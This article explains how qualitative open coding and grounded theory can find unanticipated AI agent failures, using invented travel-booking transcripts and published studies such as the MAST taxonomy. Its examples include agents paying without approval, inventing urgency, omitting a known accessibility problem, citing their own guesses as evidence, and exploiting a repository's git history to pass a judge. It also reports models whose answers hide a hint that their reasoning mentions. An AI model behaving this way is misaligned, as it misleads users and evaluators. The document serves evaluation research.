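# Qualitative open coding as a way to discover unanticipated failures of AI models

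## What is an unanticipated failure category, and why look to qualitative research for it?

Open coding is a method from social research. A reader labels passages of a text with short descriptions of what is happening in them, called codes, and builds categories from the codes rather than starting with a prepared list. Since 2025, AI researchers have applied the method to transcripts, the full records of what a language model did in a run or conversation, including its messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning. They hope to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

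In an invented transcript, a user asks an agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor) for the total cost of last year's orders from one supplier. The agent opens a spreadsheet of prices that doesn't give a currency. In its visible reasoning, it says that the supplier is a Lyon firm, so the prices are probably in euros, and it writes "prices in euros" in a notes file. Forty steps later, it reads that line and writes in its report, "All prices in euros (source: project notes)." The supplier did bill in euros, and the total is right, so it passes an automatic check against the correct total.

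The agent still failed, because it made a guess, dropped the "probably", and then cited the guess to the user as evidence. A check on the total cannot catch this, and a rule that flags missing sources would miss it too, because the report names a source. With a Swiss supplier, the same behavior could have produced a wrong total with a citation attached.

### One failure, or a kind of failure

The Lyon run is a failure case, a single instance in which a model did something wrong or unwanted. A failure category is a recurring kind of failure, defined clearly enough that someone can decide whether a new transcript belongs to it. "The agent cites its own earlier guess as outside evidence" might become a category if other transcripts show the same failure.

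Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, make the same distinction between what they call failure cases and failure modes. They define a pattern of behaviour as a predictive relationship between inputs and outputs, whereas a collection of examples is only a set of noteworthy instances and does not imply a pattern. They want patterns stated so that data could count against them. For instance, one could test the claim that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words in over 20% of its summaries. They also suggest that patterns may be easier to act on than examples. A developer can correct the Lyon report by hand, but to build a test or change the training, they need to know what the next such case will look like.

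A failure category is "unanticipated" here if it was absent from a particular team's tests, rules and lists before the team began looking. The team may later find the same category, under another name, in a list that a different laboratory published a year earlier. It is much harder to claim that nobody knew of a category, since that would require searching everyone's lists.

The usual evidence that a failure was unanticipated is modest. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to build categories from agent transcripts, then compares them with a list of failures that human experts had drawn up for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The experts had labels for invalid actions and impossible actions, but none for an agent that produces no action when the task requires one. This gap in one list hardly shows that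 nobody working with agents had ever noticed one stalling. The discovery is still useful to the team that owns the list, because a failure it has no test for can go unnoticed in its own product, even if others know about it.

### Why tests mostly find what their builders expected

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Lu and colleagues point out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench (software repairs) and WebArena (tasks on websites) show whether an agent succeeded but little about why it failed. Counts of steps and actions are just as easy to collect and explain about as little. In the Lyon run, the benchmark would not even record a failure.

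Rules have a narrower reach, because somebody has to imagine an agent deleting the wrong file before writing a rule that searches for deletions. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide whether a transcript shows a described behaviour, is more flexible because it can recognise the behaviour in any wording. But somebody still has to describe the behaviour first. A judge told to look for invented sources could well pass the Lyon run, because the notes file exists. One real judge passed an agent that had exploited a repository's git history, the record of a project's past changes.

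Ready-made lists can also hide a new failure under an existing label. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Lu and colleagues found that some agents switched rapidly between paging through results and starting over, without using anything they had seen. On the experts' list, this falls under "inefficient plan", along with other inefficiencies that need different remedies. Anyone labelling transcripts with that list will count the behaviour as another inefficient plan and miss that it is a new kind of failure.

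Tests do sometimes reveal failures nobody anticipated. When a score drops suddenly or is suspiciously high, people read the transcripts and discover the failure there. A judge with loose enough instructions may also flag things their author never foresaw, but it is then doing something close to open coding, and we would want to know how well it does it. Either way, the problem is how to read a large amount of untidy text without deciding beforehand what is in it, and social researchers have worked on that problem for about sixty years.

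Qualitative researchers, too, often start from a measured outcome that nobody can explain. *How to do a grounded theory study* (Sbaraini, Carter and colleagues, 2011) describes a study that grew out of a randomised trial in 22 private dental practices in New South Wales. Some of the practices received protocols for preventing tooth decay and for arresting it early, without drilling. During the trial, it became clear that these practices were not applying the protocols uniformly. To find out why, the researchers interviewed dentists, staff and patients, starting at the practice with the most dramatic results, and coded the interviews.

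### Coding, and the method called grounded theory

In deductive coding, the researcher applies an existing codebook, which is a list of categories with definitions, rules for applying them and examples. Framework analysis, which *Qualitative Research for One Health* describes as a deductive approach popular in health research, takes its codebook from questions that policymakers want answered. Most testing of AI models is also deductive. Open coding is inductive, which means the researcher builds the codebook from the material.

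The best-known inductive method is grounded theory, which builds categories and explanations from data by coding, comparison and further sampling. According to Charmaz's *Constructing Grounded Theory* (2006), the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed it while studying how people died in American hospitals in the early 1960s, when staff seldom spoke of death with seriously ill patients. Quantitative methods then dominated American sociology. Researchers tested hypotheses deduced from existing theories, rarely produced new theories, and treated interviews and field observation as, at best, preparation for a survey. In response, Glaser and Strauss argued in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967) that discovering theory from data was as important as testing it, and offered a systematic way to discover it.

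The core of their procedure is constant comparison. In *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, Glaser (1965) says that a researcher coding an incident for a category should compare it with the earlier incidents in that category. His example is the category "social loss", which covers nurses' remarks about what a dying patient's family, occupation or society would lose ("He was so young"). By comparing such remarks, the researchers saw that care tended to vary with the perceived loss, and that nurses usually based their first estimate of the loss on age and revised it as they learned more about the patient. However, the staff counted one 85-year-old woman as a great loss because of her "wonderful personality". Her case did not fit the pattern for age, so it warranted a closer look, while further cases that only repeated the pattern no longer needed coding. Glaser calls a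 category saturated when new incidents add nothing to it.

His second rule is to stop coding from time to time and write a memo, a note that records an idea about the categories while it is fresh. After talking to a practice manager, the interviewer in Sbaraini and colleagues' study wrote in a memo that the preventive programme apparently made no money, and asked whether this was why other practices had not adopted it. Researchers use such memos to decide what to look at next. Choosing new data to clarify what the emerging categories leave unclear is called theoretical sampling.

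*Grounded Theory Research* (Corbin and Strauss, 1990) describes three types of coding, and AI researchers have borrowed much of this vocabulary.

- Open coding breaks the data down and labels the events in it. A patient who describes resting between shaving and bathing gets the code "pacing", and so does the next patient who does something similar. "Pacing", "self-medicating" and "watching one's diet" can then go together under a broader heading, strategies for keeping an illness under control.
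- Axial coding relates a category to its subcategories by asking about conditions, context, actions and consequences, and tests the proposed relations against the data. For the Lyon failure one would ask whether it needs a long run and a notes file, and what happens to the user afterwards.
- Selective coding unifies all the categories around one core category, the main thing the study turns out to be about. A team that only wants a list of failures can do without it.

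Corbin and Strauss count a group of codes under a heading as a category only once the researcher has worked out its properties, the conditions that give rise to it and its consequences. Grouping similar transcripts and naming the group would not meet this standard.

The terms vary by author. *Discriminating among grounded theory approaches* (Rieger, 2018) compares the main versions: Glaser has no axial stage and uses "selective coding" for something narrower, Charmaz uses the terms "initial coding" and "focused coding", and the later editions of Corbin and Strauss's textbook drop "selective coding".

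Researchers disagreed about what the method can establish. In Glaser's 1965 paper, it was meant to suggest theories, leaving the testing to later and usually quantitative work. It was not designed to guarantee that two analysts working independently on the same data would reach the same results. Corbin and Strauss moved closer to verification by telling researchers to take each hypothesis back to the field and revise it until it held for all the evidence collected. Glaser objected that their procedures forced data into preconceived categories, and by the 1990s there were two rival schools. In *Remodeling Grounded Theory*, Glaser and Holton (2004) were still complaining that researchers picked out pieces of the method and used its name to lend their work legitimacy.

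Charmaz, who had studied with both founders, disputed the word "discovery". In her view, data and theories are not there waiting to be discovered, and researchers construct them through their dealings with the people and material they study. In *Using thematic analysis in psychology*, Braun and Clarke (2006) define thematic analysis as a method for identifying, analysing and reporting patterns, or themes, in data, with no obligation to produce a theory. They observed that much of the work labelled grounded theory was really a "lite" version of this kind. A study that codes transcripts and stops at a list of failure categories is therefore closer to thematic analysis, even if its title says grounded theory. In a later piece, *Everything changes… well some things do*, Braun and Clarke distinguish versions of thematic analysis built around coding reliability or a codebook from their own "reflexive"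 version, which holds that themes do not exist in the data and so cannot be found there.

This last position still allows that the agent either cited its own guess or did not. Once a definition is sharp enough, whether a transcript fits it and how often models do what it describes are matters of fact, but the reader chooses where to draw the boundary. One reader might group the Lyon run with other cases of misplaced trust in files, another with cases of false citation, and both could be describing the transcript correctly. Frequency does not settle the choice either. In one study of television talk shows that Braun and Clarke describe, the six key themes appeared in anywhere from two to 22 of the 26 programmes, and the researchers kept the rare ones because they were relevant to the research question. Someone looking for dangerous failures has good reason to keep relevant rare categories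 too.

### Routes to discovery, and what "more rigorous" could mean

Reading and coding transcripts has two main alternatives, clustering and red teaming. Clustering automatically groups texts that a numerical measure rates as similar, and a person or a model then looks at each group and describes what its members share. It can cover far more transcripts than anyone could read, but it might group the Lyon run with other runs about invoices. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail. It usually starts with people brainstorming ways the model might fail, so it can reach situations that no existing transcript contains, but only if somebody thinks of them.

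Supporters of qualitative methods say the methods make discovery more rigorous, which could mean at least three things. One is finding more of a model's failures. This is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of those failures to compare with. Madras and colleagues face the same difficulty. They count confirmed discoveries because statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, is ill-defined when the true effects cannot be listed.

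A more rigorous method can also be one that reports fewer behaviours that are not real. The false discovery rate measures this exactly. If a procedure reports R behaviours and V of them are not real, the rate is the expected value of V / max(R, 1), where the maximum only prevents division by zero. A procedure that holds the rate at 0.1 and regularly reports twenty behaviours will be wrong about at most two of them on average. When Madras and colleagues added a standard control on false discoveries to several automated discovery methods, the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same number of queries to the model. Making a method more rigorous in this sense can therefore make it less rigorous in the first, because it finds fewer real behaviours.

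The remaining sense is letting other people check how a claim was reached from the data. Corbin and Strauss ask that a published study say how the researchers chose the original sample, which events pointed to the major categories, and where a hypothesis failed to hold up. In Lu and colleagues' system, every code comes with its location in the transcript and a short verbatim quotation. A sceptic could therefore open the Lyon transcript at the right step and see whether the agent cited its own note, but might still have drawn the category differently. Corbin and Strauss expected a second investigator with the same theoretical perspective, the same rules and similar conditions to arrive at the same general scheme, which is more than Glaser had promised. A category can also be fully documented and still be worthless, if the five passages behind it are all genuine but resemble one another only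 by chance.

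## How is open coding of model transcripts done, step by step?

The first choice is how much text one code should cover: a single message or tool call, a turn (one round of reasoning and action), or a whole run. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that look for security holes in software, used a different unit for each question. The researchers coded 32,924 turns to learn what the agents spent their effort on. To learn why runs failed, one researcher read each of the 67 unsuccessful transcripts as a whole. The team judged cost-saving methods on 160 pairs of runs, each with one run that used the method and one that didn't.

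Small units are good for counting, but many failures span more than one. In the Lyon run, the line that cites the project notes looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the guess forty steps earlier. Someone looking for unknown failures does better to read the whole transcript and attach codes to incidents within it. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three annotators read failed runs this way, step by step. For each failure, the annotators recorded the step number, a short code that stayed close to the transcript, and the reason for the failure.

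### Eight runs of a travel agent

Suppose a small company runs an agent that books travel. The agent can search for flights, trains and hotels, place free holds on seats and rooms, pay with the customer's card, and edit the customer's calendar. Its team already tests for wrong dates, wrong prices, invented facts, payments without consent and failed tool calls. One team member, "the reader" from here on, opens eight transcripts.

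| Run | What happens | First codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer wants a flight to Lisbon under £150 with a checked bag. The agent books a £138 fare that excludes bags. | drops bag from search |
| 2 | The customer wants two seats to Oslo on a flight with five left. The agent holds two, holds two more at another fare, searches again and sees one seat. It writes, "Nearly sold out, so I'd pay now." | warns of scarcity |
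| 3 | The customer wants a room in Kraków and asks to approve any payment. The agent pays £110 for a non-refundable room without asking. | pays without approval |
| 4 | The customer hesitates over a flight to Rome. The agent has looked up nothing about price changes, but writes, "Fares usually jump after midnight." | predicts price rise |
| 5 | The agent puts a provisional 07:10 flight in the calendar. The customer then asks for a train instead. The agent reads the calendar and offers only afternoon trains because "you're busy that morning". | withholds morning trains |
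| 6 | The customer uses a wheelchair. The agent's reasoning notes that a hotel has no step-free entrance. The agent books it and describes it as "close to the station". | books unsuitable hotel; omits access problem |
| 7 | A payment page times out. The agent submits the card four times and the bank blocks it. The agent writes, "Your bank has a problem with your card." | blames bank |
| 8 | The customer wants two seats to Vienna. The agent holds two, searches again and writes, "Three left, not counting the two I'm holding for you." | corrects count for own hold |

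She reads each run from start to finish without looking at the team's list, and writes a code wherever something happens that might matter, including things that go well. A reader who collected only failures would have skipped run 8, which contains none.

Her codes begin with a verb. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, reworded all their codes as "verb + noun" to keep them at one level of abstraction. "Warns of scarcity" names something the agent did, whereas "poor communication" would already be a vague category. Beginners often make the opposite mistake of being too specific. According to Kelle (2005), in *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?*, Strauss noticed that they tend to merely summarise a sentence or paragraph. A summary of run 2 fits only that run, but a code is useful only if it could apply again.

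The same tool call can also need different codes. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* coded turns by their visible purpose, so a text search that tested a suspicion about a vulnerability got a different code from one that located a file. Similarly, the travel agent places some holds to keep a seat for the customer and others only to compare fares.

She records the run, the step and a quotation next to each code. For run 2, the entry might be "step 14, warns of scarcity: 'Nearly sold out, so I'd pay now.'" A colleague can use the quotation to check what the agent wrote. The quotation doesn't explain why only one seat was left, a question she hasn't yet asked at this stage.

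### A first grouping that fails

She gets nine codes from the eight runs and sorts them by subject. Runs 2 and 4 go under "pressure to buy", runs 1, 5 and 6 under "ignores what the customer needs", and runs 3 and 7 under "payment trouble". Run 8 is left over. The grouping looks sensible, and the team could act on it straight away, for example by instructing the agent not to hurry customers.

It falls apart once she compares the incidents within a group, as Glaser requires. In run 4, nothing in the transcript supports the warning about fares. In run 2, the search result really did show one seat. An instruction not to invent urgency might cure run 4, but it would do little for run 2, where the agent had a number to point to. So she scrolls back to find out where the number came from, and then writes a memo:

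> Run 2 isn't sales talk. The count is correct, but four of the five seats went because the agent itself was holding them. In run 8 it had the same problem and accounted for it. Where else does the agent run into things it left behind earlier? I should check the calendar in run 5 and the card in run 7.

The busy morning in run 5 turns out to be the agent's own provisional entry. In run 7, the bank blocked the card because the agent had submitted it four times. In three failures, the agent changes something, later comes across the change, and mistakes it for a fact about the customer or the market. Sorting by subject had hidden this pattern by putting seats, calendars and cards in separate groups. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), which examines insecure code written by agents, also sorts failures by mechanism, so one standard family of vulnerability can appear under several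 codes if agents produce it in several ways.

None of the team's five tests covers the new category. In run 2 the date and price are right, every tool call worked, and the agent invented nothing. The agent read the tool's output correctly and was wrong only about where it came from. A coder could force run 2 into the entry for misinterpreting a tool's output in Barke and colleagues' published list of nine causes of failure, but that would group it with agents that misread a table. To list this failure beforehand, someone would have had to imagine an agent failing to recognise the effects of its own actions, which is not an obvious concern when testing a booking service.

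She can now begin axial coding by asking what conditions lead to the failure and what its consequences are. The failure seems to occur only when a tool leaves something behind and a later step looks in the same place. The consequences differ between customers. One hurries, another loses the morning trains, and a third calls the bank for no reason.

### The codebook, and a second reading

The reader writes a definition for each category, with rules for what belongs and what doesn't, because a name and three examples aren't enough for a colleague to code new runs the same way.

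| Category | Include when | Exclude when | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes own effects for outside facts | the agent caused a change, observes it later, and treats it as something it had no part in | the agent allows for its own part (run 8), or only repeats an earlier guess and has changed nothing outside its notes (the Lyon run) | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| Asserts without evidence | nothing in the transcript supports a claim about prices or availability | a search result supports the claim, even if the agent misunderstood it | 4 |
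| Loses a requirement | the agent never checks an option against something the customer asked for | the agent checks, and sees that the option fails | 1 |
| Books despite a known problem | the agent notes that an option fails a requirement and books it anyway | the customer has accepted the problem | 6 |
| Omits a known problem | the agent notes a problem that matters to the customer and leaves it out of its message | the customer already knows | 6 |
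| Pays without approval | the customer asked to approve payments and the agent didn't wait | the agent only places a free hold | 3 |

Near misses supply the best exclusion rules. Without run 8, the first category might have included every run where the agent checks a seat count after placing a hold. Gao and colleagues keep a library of such borderline passages, each with its agreed label and the rule behind it. Barke and colleagues turned each category into a few yes/no questions. For the first category here, two would be enough: did the agent cause what it observed, and did it treat the observation as independent of itself? Five of the six categories are still based on only one run, so they are provisional until another case turns up.

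Run 3 appears in the first row because the reader rereads the earlier transcripts with the new definition in mind. On the first reading she had noticed only the payment. This time she also notices two searches. The agent had placed a hold on the last room at £92, then searched again, saw £110, and wrote in its reasoning, "The price is climbing, secure it now."

Barke and colleagues merged related codes as they went along, froze the definitions once new transcripts stopped producing new kinds of failure, and then relabelled the earlier transcripts. Glaser advised against such recoding in large studies. If a new category appears after hundreds of pages, he wrote, the analyst should start using it from there and go back only if it fails to saturate and is central to the theory, because the earlier pages will probably change the theory little. That is reasonable for someone who wants a theory,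 but a team that also wants to know how often a failure occurs has to recode, or it will undercount cases in the early transcripts.

### The version that developers learn

Most people who open-code transcripts at work have probably never read Glaser. Many learn a shorter procedure from Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) have a developer start by gathering representative transcripts, or generating some if the product has no users yet. One person, who should know the subject and ideally acts as a "benevolent dictator" with the final say, writes free-form notes on what went wrong. They then sort the notes into categories, count the failures in each, and repeat the process. Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note only the first failure in each transcript, because early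 errors cause later ones.

The recommended number of transcripts to read has changed. When Strick van Linschoten (2025) took the notes on the course in *Error analysis to find failure modes*, the target was 100, which Husain acknowledged was a magic number to get people started. In the version revised in September 2026, the developer annotates at least 30 transcripts alone. An AI agent then searches a varied pool of about 100 for more cases of the failures already described, and the developer accepts or rejects its suggestions until nothing new comes up.

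The workflow keeps the open reading and repeated rounds of grounded theory, but leaves out much of what makes grounded theory a method for explaining things. It has no memos and does not require comparing each incident with earlier ones. "Axial coding" here means grouping similar notes, whereas Corbin and Strauss used the term for working out a category's conditions and consequences. According to Strick van Linschoten's notes, the developer needs to identify the pattern of failure but not why it happened.

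This saves a lot of time. The course notes allow about an hour for 100 transcripts, or 36 seconds each. Barke and colleagues' annotators averaged 20 to 24 minutes per transcript and needed 62.5 hours for 170. Lu and colleagues hand the coding to language models to avoid this kind of workload. The comparison is a little unfair, since Barke and colleagues' transcripts were long and the annotators also had to locate the decisive step in each. But at 36 seconds a transcript, a reader would be unlikely to trace the single seat in run 2 back to the agent's holds, and the run would probably stay under "pressure to buy". Missing such causes may be acceptable for a team that has to fix its most common problems this month, but it matters more to someone looking for failures that nobody has named yet.

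Noting only the first failure in each transcript also misses later ones. In run 3, the agent misreads the price and then pays without permission. The note would cover only the misreading, though the customer will complain about the payment. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 transcripts from Magentic-One, a system in which several agents work together. One note per transcript would have kept at most 44 of them, about 15%.

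The "first" failure can also be defined in different ways. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says to look for the first failure that materially changed the available path to success, such as a plan that sends all later work to the wrong part of a program. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one run from an older dataset, the existing label marked a failure that the system then got around by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. By their definition, the decisive error came later, when an agent made up a file path. They could tell the two apart because they had marked every failure before choosing one.

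*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that the evidence for its protocol is limited and that no controlled result shows that the protocol improves an agent system. Its author does report that an early taxonomy for their own project left out the failures that dominated the project's transcripts, although public lists covered related failures.

### Criteria change during the reading

The travel codebook changed because the reader saw more runs, and this seems to be normal. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs as good or bad. The model's task was to extract the names of things from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

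Participants wanted to add grading criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Five of the nine participants did both. Two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of the two also mentioned, twice, giving a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

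The course notes tell developers to welcome drift as a sign that they understand their data better. That fits the travel example, where the second grouping improved on the first. The proper-noun rule is less clear, because the two participants may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could do. Someone reading transcripts for dangerous behaviour could also lower their standard, and stop coding small deceptions after the fortieth because they have come to look ordinary.

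Later studies have found drift again. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 practitioners using a language model to score records such as essays and patient descriptions. These practitioners also discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians, mathematics teachers and lay users to write criteria after reading only the prompt, then to revise or add to them after reading three outputs. Before seeing the outputs, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable; afterward, they wrote 4.2 on average. So reading the outputs brought out criteria they had not thought of. But criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 to 0.6. Szymanski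 and colleagues suspect that concrete outputs narrow people's attention to what is on the page. They also found that experts had stated much of their professional knowledge before seeing any outputs.

Some of the change may be inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each person's two ratings agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 would be perfect), though the weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. Rating ideas differs from coding transcripts, but the result is a reason not to treat every changed judgement as an insight.

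Given these studies, the reader can take a simple precaution. Before opening the first transcript, she can write down which failures she expects and what would count as each, then put the list away. The list preserves expert knowledge that reading might crowd out, and it gives the team a dated record to check against when it later claims that a category was unanticipated.

### What a reader is able to notice

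The reader saw what runs 2, 5 and 7 had in common because she already had some idea that an observer can disturb what it observes. Without that idea, she might never have moved run 2 out of "pressure to buy". Glaser and Strauss used the term "theoretical sensitivity" for the ability to see what is relevant in data and to think about it in theoretical terms.

As Kelle points out, Glaser and Strauss advised researchers in their 1967 book to ignore the literature on their subject at first, so that it doesn't contaminate the categories that "emerge" from the data. Yet they also wrote in the book that no researcher approaches reality as a blank slate. They later resolved this conflict in different ways. Glaser offered a long, loose list of general concepts, such as causes, degrees and social norms, for researchers to use as the material seemed to require. Strauss, with Corbin, gave researchers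 a single scheme, the questions of axial coding, to apply to everything.

Glaser made his charge of forcing against that scheme in a 1992 book, where he also insisted that researchers should not review the literature on their subject, because it would hamper them in generating their own categories. Kelle partly agrees about the scheme, because it comes from a particular theory of human action. But he thinks Glaser greatly exaggerates the danger, since the theory is broad enough to fit most accounts of what people do. Trying to read without preconceptions can also go wrong. Kelle quotes junior researchers who tried it, treated every word of their interviews as significant, and ended up with an unmanageable mass of codes. In *Taking an Analytic Journey*, Corbin too lists, among the beliefs of "the old days", the idea that theory is embedded in the data and will emerge.

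Glaser's worry applies more strongly to model transcripts than Kelle allows for interviews. Strauss and Corbin's scheme emphasises the actors' intentions and goals. Dentists and patients have these, but whether a language model does, and which ones, is often what the reader is trying to find out. The label "pressure to buy" implied that the agent in run 2 was trying to make a sale, when it had only failed to recognise the effect of its own holds.

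Gao and colleagues' codebook shows what forcing can look like. They built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers, but began with categories from an existing theoretical framework for language agents. They kept subcategories that matched no sentence in their material, but marked them in grey so readers can see which ones rest on theory alone. They also kept "learning" and "reflecting" separate, partly on theoretical grounds, although the papers often used the terms interchangeably. The framework did help them notice behaviour, however. An earlier analysis of a software-repair agent had sorted its commands into stages such as editing and submission, and with their codebook Gao and colleagues also identified where the agent planned, evaluated results and changed its approach.

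Kelle's remedy is to start with concepts too general to predict anything. An example is the question "What information did the agent have at this point, and where did it come from?" The reader can ask this about any of the eight runs without first deciding what kind of failure each contains, and asking it would have led the reader to the holds in run 2 much sooner.

### What the agent did and what it said

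Run 6 needs more than one code because the agent's reasoning doesn't match its later actions. The agent noted in its reasoning that the hotel had no step-free entrance, then booked the hotel and mentioned only the station in its message to the customer. A single code such as "hides the access problem to complete the booking" would merge these observations and add a motive that nobody observed. The agent might equally have lost track of the entrance between steps.

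A model's reasoning often differs from the message it shows the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The 55.4% figure varied by model from 19.6% to 94.7%, so a reader used to one model's transcripts may misread another's. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, some as common as "source" and "pattern", so the percentages are approximate.

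In another 11.8% of the cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. Young could suspect its influence only because he had planted it and knew which answer it favoured. Someone reading an ordinary transcript doesn't have that information, and could code every line without finding what influenced the model.

Actions can contradict reasoning as well. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving around a simulated grid correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction, then chose that direction anyway. Three cases don't establish how common this is, but they show that coders can't assume a model will act on its stated beliefs.

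Some researchers therefore code the layers separately. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) independently sorts each turn's reasoning and its visible execution into the same eight kinds of activity, including planning, retrieving and verifying. This showed that agents told to reason harder may spend less of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already have, and more on interpreting and checking what their tools return. A single code per turn could not have shown this.

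For the travel codebook, this means separate columns for what the agent reasoned, what it did and what it told the customer. With these columns, the new category looks a little less uniform. In runs 2, 5 and 7, the messages and tool calls show that the agent presented the effects of its own actions to the customer as outside facts. In run 3, the hold, the higher price and the payment are equally easy to check, but the only evidence linking them is one sentence of the agent's reasoning. The reader should keep run 3 in the category and mark it as the weakest of the four.

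## What has close reading of transcripts found?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, tested seven open-source systems that divide a task among several agents and measured failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. To find out why the systems failed, they used grounded theory to build a list of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

The team used theoretical sampling to pick five of the systems that differed in purpose and design, and six experts read 150 transcripts from them. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. HyperAgent repairs software. In AppWorld, one agent supervises others that each run a service such as email or music. The team used AG2 for maths problems. The experts open-coded the failures, compared them across systems, wrote memos, and stopped when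 they found no new kinds of failure in further transcripts. Three annotators then labelled 15 of the transcripts in three rounds, rewriting, merging or dropping definitions after each round until they largely agreed.

Each expert spent over 20 hours on the first stage, for a total of more than 120 hours. The transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines. If the experts divided them up, they spent about 48 minutes on each, reading about 300 lines a minute. If everyone read everything, each reader spent about eight minutes per transcript. Either way, they must have skimmed much of the text, and a failure like the one in the Lyon run is easy to miss when skimming.

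The result was 14 failure categories, which Cemri and colleagues call failure modes, in three groups.

| Group | Failure category | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
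| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% |

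The shares come from a second stage, in which an LLM judge (OpenAI's o1, given the definitions and some worked examples) labelled 1,642 transcripts from all seven systems, at an average cost of about $1.80 each. The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures the judge labelled, and the share of transcripts with a given type of failure could be much higher. Because this stage was deductive, the judge could choose only from the 14 categories, and labelling more transcripts couldn't reveal new ones.

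Much of the list names problems that were already known. Developers who used such systems in 2025 had probably seen agents repeat themselves, forget instructions and stop too early, and Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had noted some of the types. Without a record of what the six experts expected beforehand, nobody can tell which of the 14 types surprised them.

Close reading was more informative when different failures had the same visible result. For example, an agent may lack a piece of information because another agent withheld it, because the agent ignored it, or because the system dropped it from the conversation. In one AppWorld transcript, the agent in charge of the phone had the required username format but never passed it to the supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it and kept failing to log in.

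Weak checking is the best candidate for an unanticipated category of failure. ChatDev has agents that review and test code, and their prompts asked for thorough verification, so a developer who had written those prompts would have had reason to expect it. In the transcripts, these agents often checked little more than whether the program compiled or contained leftover TODO comments. One chess program passed its reviews without being tested against the rules of chess. Weak checking was also common in successful runs, so a team that read only failed runs would have underestimated how often it occurred.

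### Faults of the system or of the model

Cemri and colleagues focused on failures that a better system design could reduce. They accept that some failures come from the language model itself, such as hallucination (stating invented facts), but they largely left those aside, and they don't claim that MAST is exhaustive. This focus makes sense for developers, who can rewrite a workflow more easily than they can retrain a model, but it filtered what was supposed to be a reading without hypotheses. Invented facts have no obvious place among the 14 categories, and their absence is not evidence that they are rare.

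The focus also affected the names of the failure categories. "System design issue" names a cause, which a reader can't see in a transcript. When the team asked ChatDev for a word-guessing game without a fixed word list, it produced one with a fixed list. Cemri and colleagues attribute this to the way the system interprets specifications, but the model may have failed to follow an instruction. Some of their own figures support the second explanation. They ran the same ChatDev system 100 times with each of two open models. Agents disobeyed their roles in 4 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder and in 45 with CodeLlama, a smaller and weaker model. The conversation history went missing in 1 run with Qwen2.5-Coder and in 46 with CodeLlama.

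They would reply that a well-designed system gets better results from any given model, and they tested this by changing ChatDev. Transcripts had shown the agent playing the chief product officer ending discussions with the chief executive before the two had dealt with all the constraints. The team rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and also told the reviewing agents to look for unusual cases specific to each task. Success on a set of small programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

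The set had only 32 tasks, so the gain was from 8 solved to 11, which could easily be chance. A larger redesign, in which work continued until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied with the reviews, solved 13. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the new prompts raised success from 89.6% to 90.3%, and the redesign raised it to 91.5%. Cemri and colleagues don't regard these improvements as substantial. The new prompts also changed two things at once, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that the role failure was responsible. The experiment still illustrates why a team might keep rare categories, since disobeying a role made up only 1.5% of the labelled failures but was the one that suggested an easy repair.

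### What bug reports add

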